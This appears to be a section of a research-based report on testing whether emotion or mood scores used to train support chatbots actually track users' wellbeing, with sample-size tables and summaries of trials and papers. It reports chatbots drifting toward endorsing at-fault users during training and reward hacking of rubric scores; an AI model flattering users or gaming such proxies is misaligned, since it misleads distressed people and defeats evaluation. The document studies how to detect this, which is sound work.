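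Next, the developer should check whether the score only measures how warm a reply is, how long it is, or how far it takes the user's side. One way is to vary one of these features at a time in replies to the same message, for example by adding a sympathetic phrase, repeating a point in more words, or telling a woman whose sister skipped her birthday dinner that her sister treated her badly. The score fails if it rises when a reply repeats itself or sides with a user who was at fault. It also fails if it no longer predicts later symptoms after adjusting for all three features.

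This test should include both distressed and calm users. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) compared how strongly six commercial models endorsed premature decisions when users gave the same facts with and without distress. A Google model made the original ratings. When a judge from another company rated the responses, average endorsement was 27.9 without distress and 41.8 with it. The effect varied widely, from a rise of 25.2 for one Gemini model to no significant change for Claude Opus. Distress and endorsement may therefore be correlated in a developer's data, and a test that uses only calm conversations could miss this.

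The fourth test repeats the others separately for each group and language. People differ in how openly they write about sadness, and a rater may misread someone writing in a second language. The score fails for a group if it doesn't predict that group's outcomes or consistently rates its members too high or too low. Combining the groups' data can hide such a failure. Schultzberg constructs two classes of product changes in which the score is useless within each class, yet the combined data give a squared correlation of 0.81 between score and outcome, because the classes differ on both. Two language groups with different average moods and recovery rates could produce the same misleading correlation.

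### Repeating the tests during training

Since a score can stop tracking wellbeing once training begins, the developer should repeat all four tests on versions saved at several points in training. In Zhang, Xie and colleagues' chatbots, endorsement of at-fault posters had risen from 34% to between 40% and 42% by step 30 when half of the simulated users sought approval. With RLVER's standard mix, the rise appeared only at step 60 in one run and step 100 in another, so a developer who checked only at step 30 would have missed it.

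*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes a way to run these checks without measuring the expensive outcome for every user. The developer measures it in a small sample of users of the original chatbot and learns what outcome each score predicts. For every new version, the developer measures the outcome in another small sample and subtracts the predicted outcome from the measured one. If the average difference is clearly above or below zero, the relationship between score and outcome has changed.

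In the three-version example, a score of 80 predicts a 6-point fall in depression, but users of the heavily trained version improve by only 3 points on average, a difference of −3. If the original relationship between score and improvement is already well established, about 80 users would be enough to detect even a 1-point difference most of the time. The users must be comparable, though, because a version tested on people with milder depression could fail this check without being any worse.

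Landesberg and Narayan tried the method on 4,961 prompts and five versions of a chatbot. It correctly flagged a version designed to be unhelpful, whose quality was 0.31 lower than its scores predicted. The method ranked pairs of versions correctly 99% of the time at one-fourteenth of the cost when the expensive measure was applied to 5% of the data. But the expensive measure was itself a rating by GPT-5. In counselling, it would be a questionnaire given weeks later, which would cost far more and which some users would never complete.

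### How many people the tests need

Cohen (1992), in *A Power Primer*, tabulated sample sizes for studies with an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size, which remains a common target. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number of people needed to detect a correlation r is about

n = 3 + (2.80 / z)², where z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)].

For a correlation of 0.3, z is 0.31 and n is 85. To compare two versions, each needs about 15.7/d² people, where d is the difference in standard deviations. A difference of 0.2 therefore requires about 390 people per version. The same approach gives rough numbers for the other tests:

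| What the study should detect | People needed |
|---|---|
| A correlation of 0.3 between the score and people's own reports | 85 |
| A correlation of 0.1 with later symptoms, beyond their starting level | 780 |
| A correlation of 0.3 in one language and 0.1 in another | 360 per language |
| A difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two versions | 390 per version |
| A rise from 10% to 15% in the share of users who get worse | 685 per version |

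These are the minimum numbers of people who must complete the study. If a third drop out, as in the trial of the breakup chatbot, researchers have to recruit about 585 people per version to end up with 390. Estimating a correlation precisely takes more people than detecting one. A correlation of 0.3 in a sample of 85 people has a 95% confidence interval of 0.09 to 0.48, and narrowing this to roughly 0.1 in either direction would take about 320 people.

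If symptoms at the start of the trial correlate at 0.6 with symptoms at the end, adjusting for the starting symptoms cuts the 390 to about 250. When a trial compares three versions with each other, correcting for the three comparisons raises the 390 to about 520.

### A randomised comparison with follow-up

The final test is to randomly assign people to the original chatbot, a version trained lightly on the score, or one trained heavily on it. The main outcome should be symptoms or wellbeing weeks or months later, and the trial should also measure loneliness and daily functioning. The score fails this test if the versions that raise it most do not help people most.

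Kirk, Davidson and colleagues came close to this design in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They made five versions of a Llama model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and personal, that differed in how strongly their replies encouraged a relationship with the user. They made these versions with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to the model's internal activity to push its replies towards or away from a trait. They assigned 2,028 British adults to each talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the study.

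People felt about 2.5 points better after talking to the relationship-seeking versions than after talking to the cold ones. But after four weeks, the difference in emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, was 0.00 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), which rules out even a small average benefit or harm. A developer who chose between these versions by mood would have picked a relationship-seeking one without improving users' emotional health.

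The mood advantage also faded during the month. So did the warm versions' lead in engagement ratings, which fell from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth. A test based on a single conversation would have overestimated both. People liked a moderately warm version best, so Kirk and colleagues would have misjudged the effect of warmth if they had compared only the two extremes. Their participants came from the general public and many were not seeking support, so people in distress might respond differently. The researchers also set the degree of warmth directly instead of training on an emotion score.

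A trial should count the people who get worse as well as compare averages. Suppose all 100 users of one version improve by 4 points, while 90 users of another improve by 6 and the remaining ten get worse by 8. The second version has the better average, at 4.6 points, even though it harmed ten people. Kirk and colleagues looked for people who became more distressed at parting from the chatbot while liking it less, a possible sign of dependence. They estimated one additional case for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional rather than political. The average for emotional health would not have shown these cases.

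One trial compares only the versions in it. To learn whether the score can be trusted for future versions, a developer would need to measure the effects of many versions on wellbeing. Testing fifteen versions on 390 people each would take 5,850 people, before allowing for dropouts. That is a lot for a university to recruit, but not for a company with millions of users. Such trials need not be slow, since those by Kirk and colleagues and by Fang and colleagues each took four weeks.

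Delay may be a bigger obstacle than cost. A developer that updates its chatbot every month will have replaced a version before a three-month follow-up ends. The results are useful if the next update resembles the ones already tested, but after a change in training method the score may no longer track wellbeing. Developers would need trials even with a good surrogate. In Schultzberg's example with a true R² of 0.6, a developer that accepts at most a 10% risk of a wrong decision could approve or reject only 20% of changes from the score alone, and would have to test the other 80% with users.

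### What developers can do meanwhile

A developer without this evidence can still use an emotion score as an alarm. Suppose 50 of 1,000 users are getting worse, and the score flags 30 of them and 95 of the others. Only about a quarter of the alarms are correct, but a person can check 125 users far more easily than 1,000. The developer must not train the chatbot to reduce the number of alarms, because that would turn the score back into a target.

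The developer could also use the score as a constraint. They could train the chatbot for something else, such as accurate information or good questions, and require only that users' average mood score stay above the original chatbot's level. In the three-version example, training with a minimum of 60 would not reward the chatbot for raising the score to 80. A minimum does not guarantee good support, but it makes a very cold chatbot less likely without encouraging ever more reassurance.

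Separate requirements are better than one combined score, because no amount of rapport should make up for a failure on privacy. Sobowale and Humphrey (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of Psychotherapy Conversational Agents*, rated four popular therapy chatbots on several scales from 0 to 1. The chatbots scored between 0.75 and 1 for rapport and boundaries, but averaged 0.017 for privacy and harm. These figures are rough, since two researchers both played the clients and did the scoring.

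It also helps to keep one judge out of training, preferably a model from a different company. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a separate judge and compared it with human ratings at 24 points sampled from different training runs. Sampling across training helps because a judge may become less accurate as the chatbot changes. The average error was 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1, which could hide a small difference between versions, and two of the researchers did the human ratings themselves. A separate judge also stops being independent if the developer keeps choosing whichever version it scores highest.

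After release, the developer should still run user tests on some of the changes that score well. Schultzberg recommends testing a random share of them, because a company that skips user tests whenever the score looks good will stop collecting the data that could reveal a problem.

Developers who train with simulated users should publish what those users want. Zhang, Xie and colleagues argue that this mix of wants deserves as much scrutiny as the reward. Developers could also report endorsement separately for users who were at fault and users who were not, including those who asked for honesty.

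### Training for wellbeing directly

In *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (August 2026), Anderson, Kumar and colleagues argued that every provider should offer at least one widely available mode that aims at long-term wellbeing instead of immediate approval. Users would choose the mode and the chatbot's role, which could be to carry out requests, think a problem through with them or challenge them. The chatbot would briefly explain any disagreement, and users could overrule it.

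The proposal includes three kinds of training signal, each harder to obtain than the last. The first rewards single replies for behaviour that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as inviting someone to consider another person's perspective. The second uses a model that predicts from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The third compares whole conversations by their later results, such as whether people regret what they decided. In the sister example, the first signal would reward "Did she say why she didn't come?" immediately, while the third would depend on what later happened between the sisters.

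The two signals that are easier to collect are also stand-ins for wellbeing, and training could exploit them as it exploits a mood score. For example, a chatbot might bring up the other person's perspective in every reply, even when the user has been badly treated. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that such signals need to be validated against real outcomes. Even delayed ratings are imperfect, because a chatbot could persuade people that their decisions were good, and people who are doing badly may not answer.

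Anderson and colleagues also answer four objections. One is that training on preferences produces chatbots most people like, while a chatbot trained for wellbeing could seem intrusive or moralising. They reply that they want to add a mode and leave the default unchanged. This is a reasonable answer for people who would dislike the mode, but anyone who doesn't choose it still gets the chatbot whose incentives they criticise. Someone who wants to hear that they are right is unlikely to choose a chatbot that challenges them.

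Another objection is that long-term outcomes are too noisy and too private to use in training. The researchers propose voluntary follow-ups that collect as little data as possible, and note that companies already train on engagement and similar measures without checking their long-term effects. This is a good argument for collecting outcomes to evaluate chatbots, but a weaker one for using them as rewards, which would require far more data.

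Critics may also call the idea paternalistic, since someone has to decide what wellbeing is. The paper proposes choice, explanation and the right to overrule the chatbot as safeguards, but concedes that defaults and labels can still steer people. Choosing a role could also have an unwanted effect, because a clear label can help a chatbot please people as easily as challenge them. When Zhang, Xie and colleagues told their chatbots what users wanted, the chatbots endorsed nearly everyone who wanted approval.

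The last objection is that better product design would be enough, without any change to training. Anderson and colleagues answer that menus and reminders will keep conflicting with a model trained to seek approval. They may be right, but the paper reports no experiment comparing the two approaches. A provider that launched such a mode could run one by first giving it to a random half of the people who ask for it, then following up with both halves.
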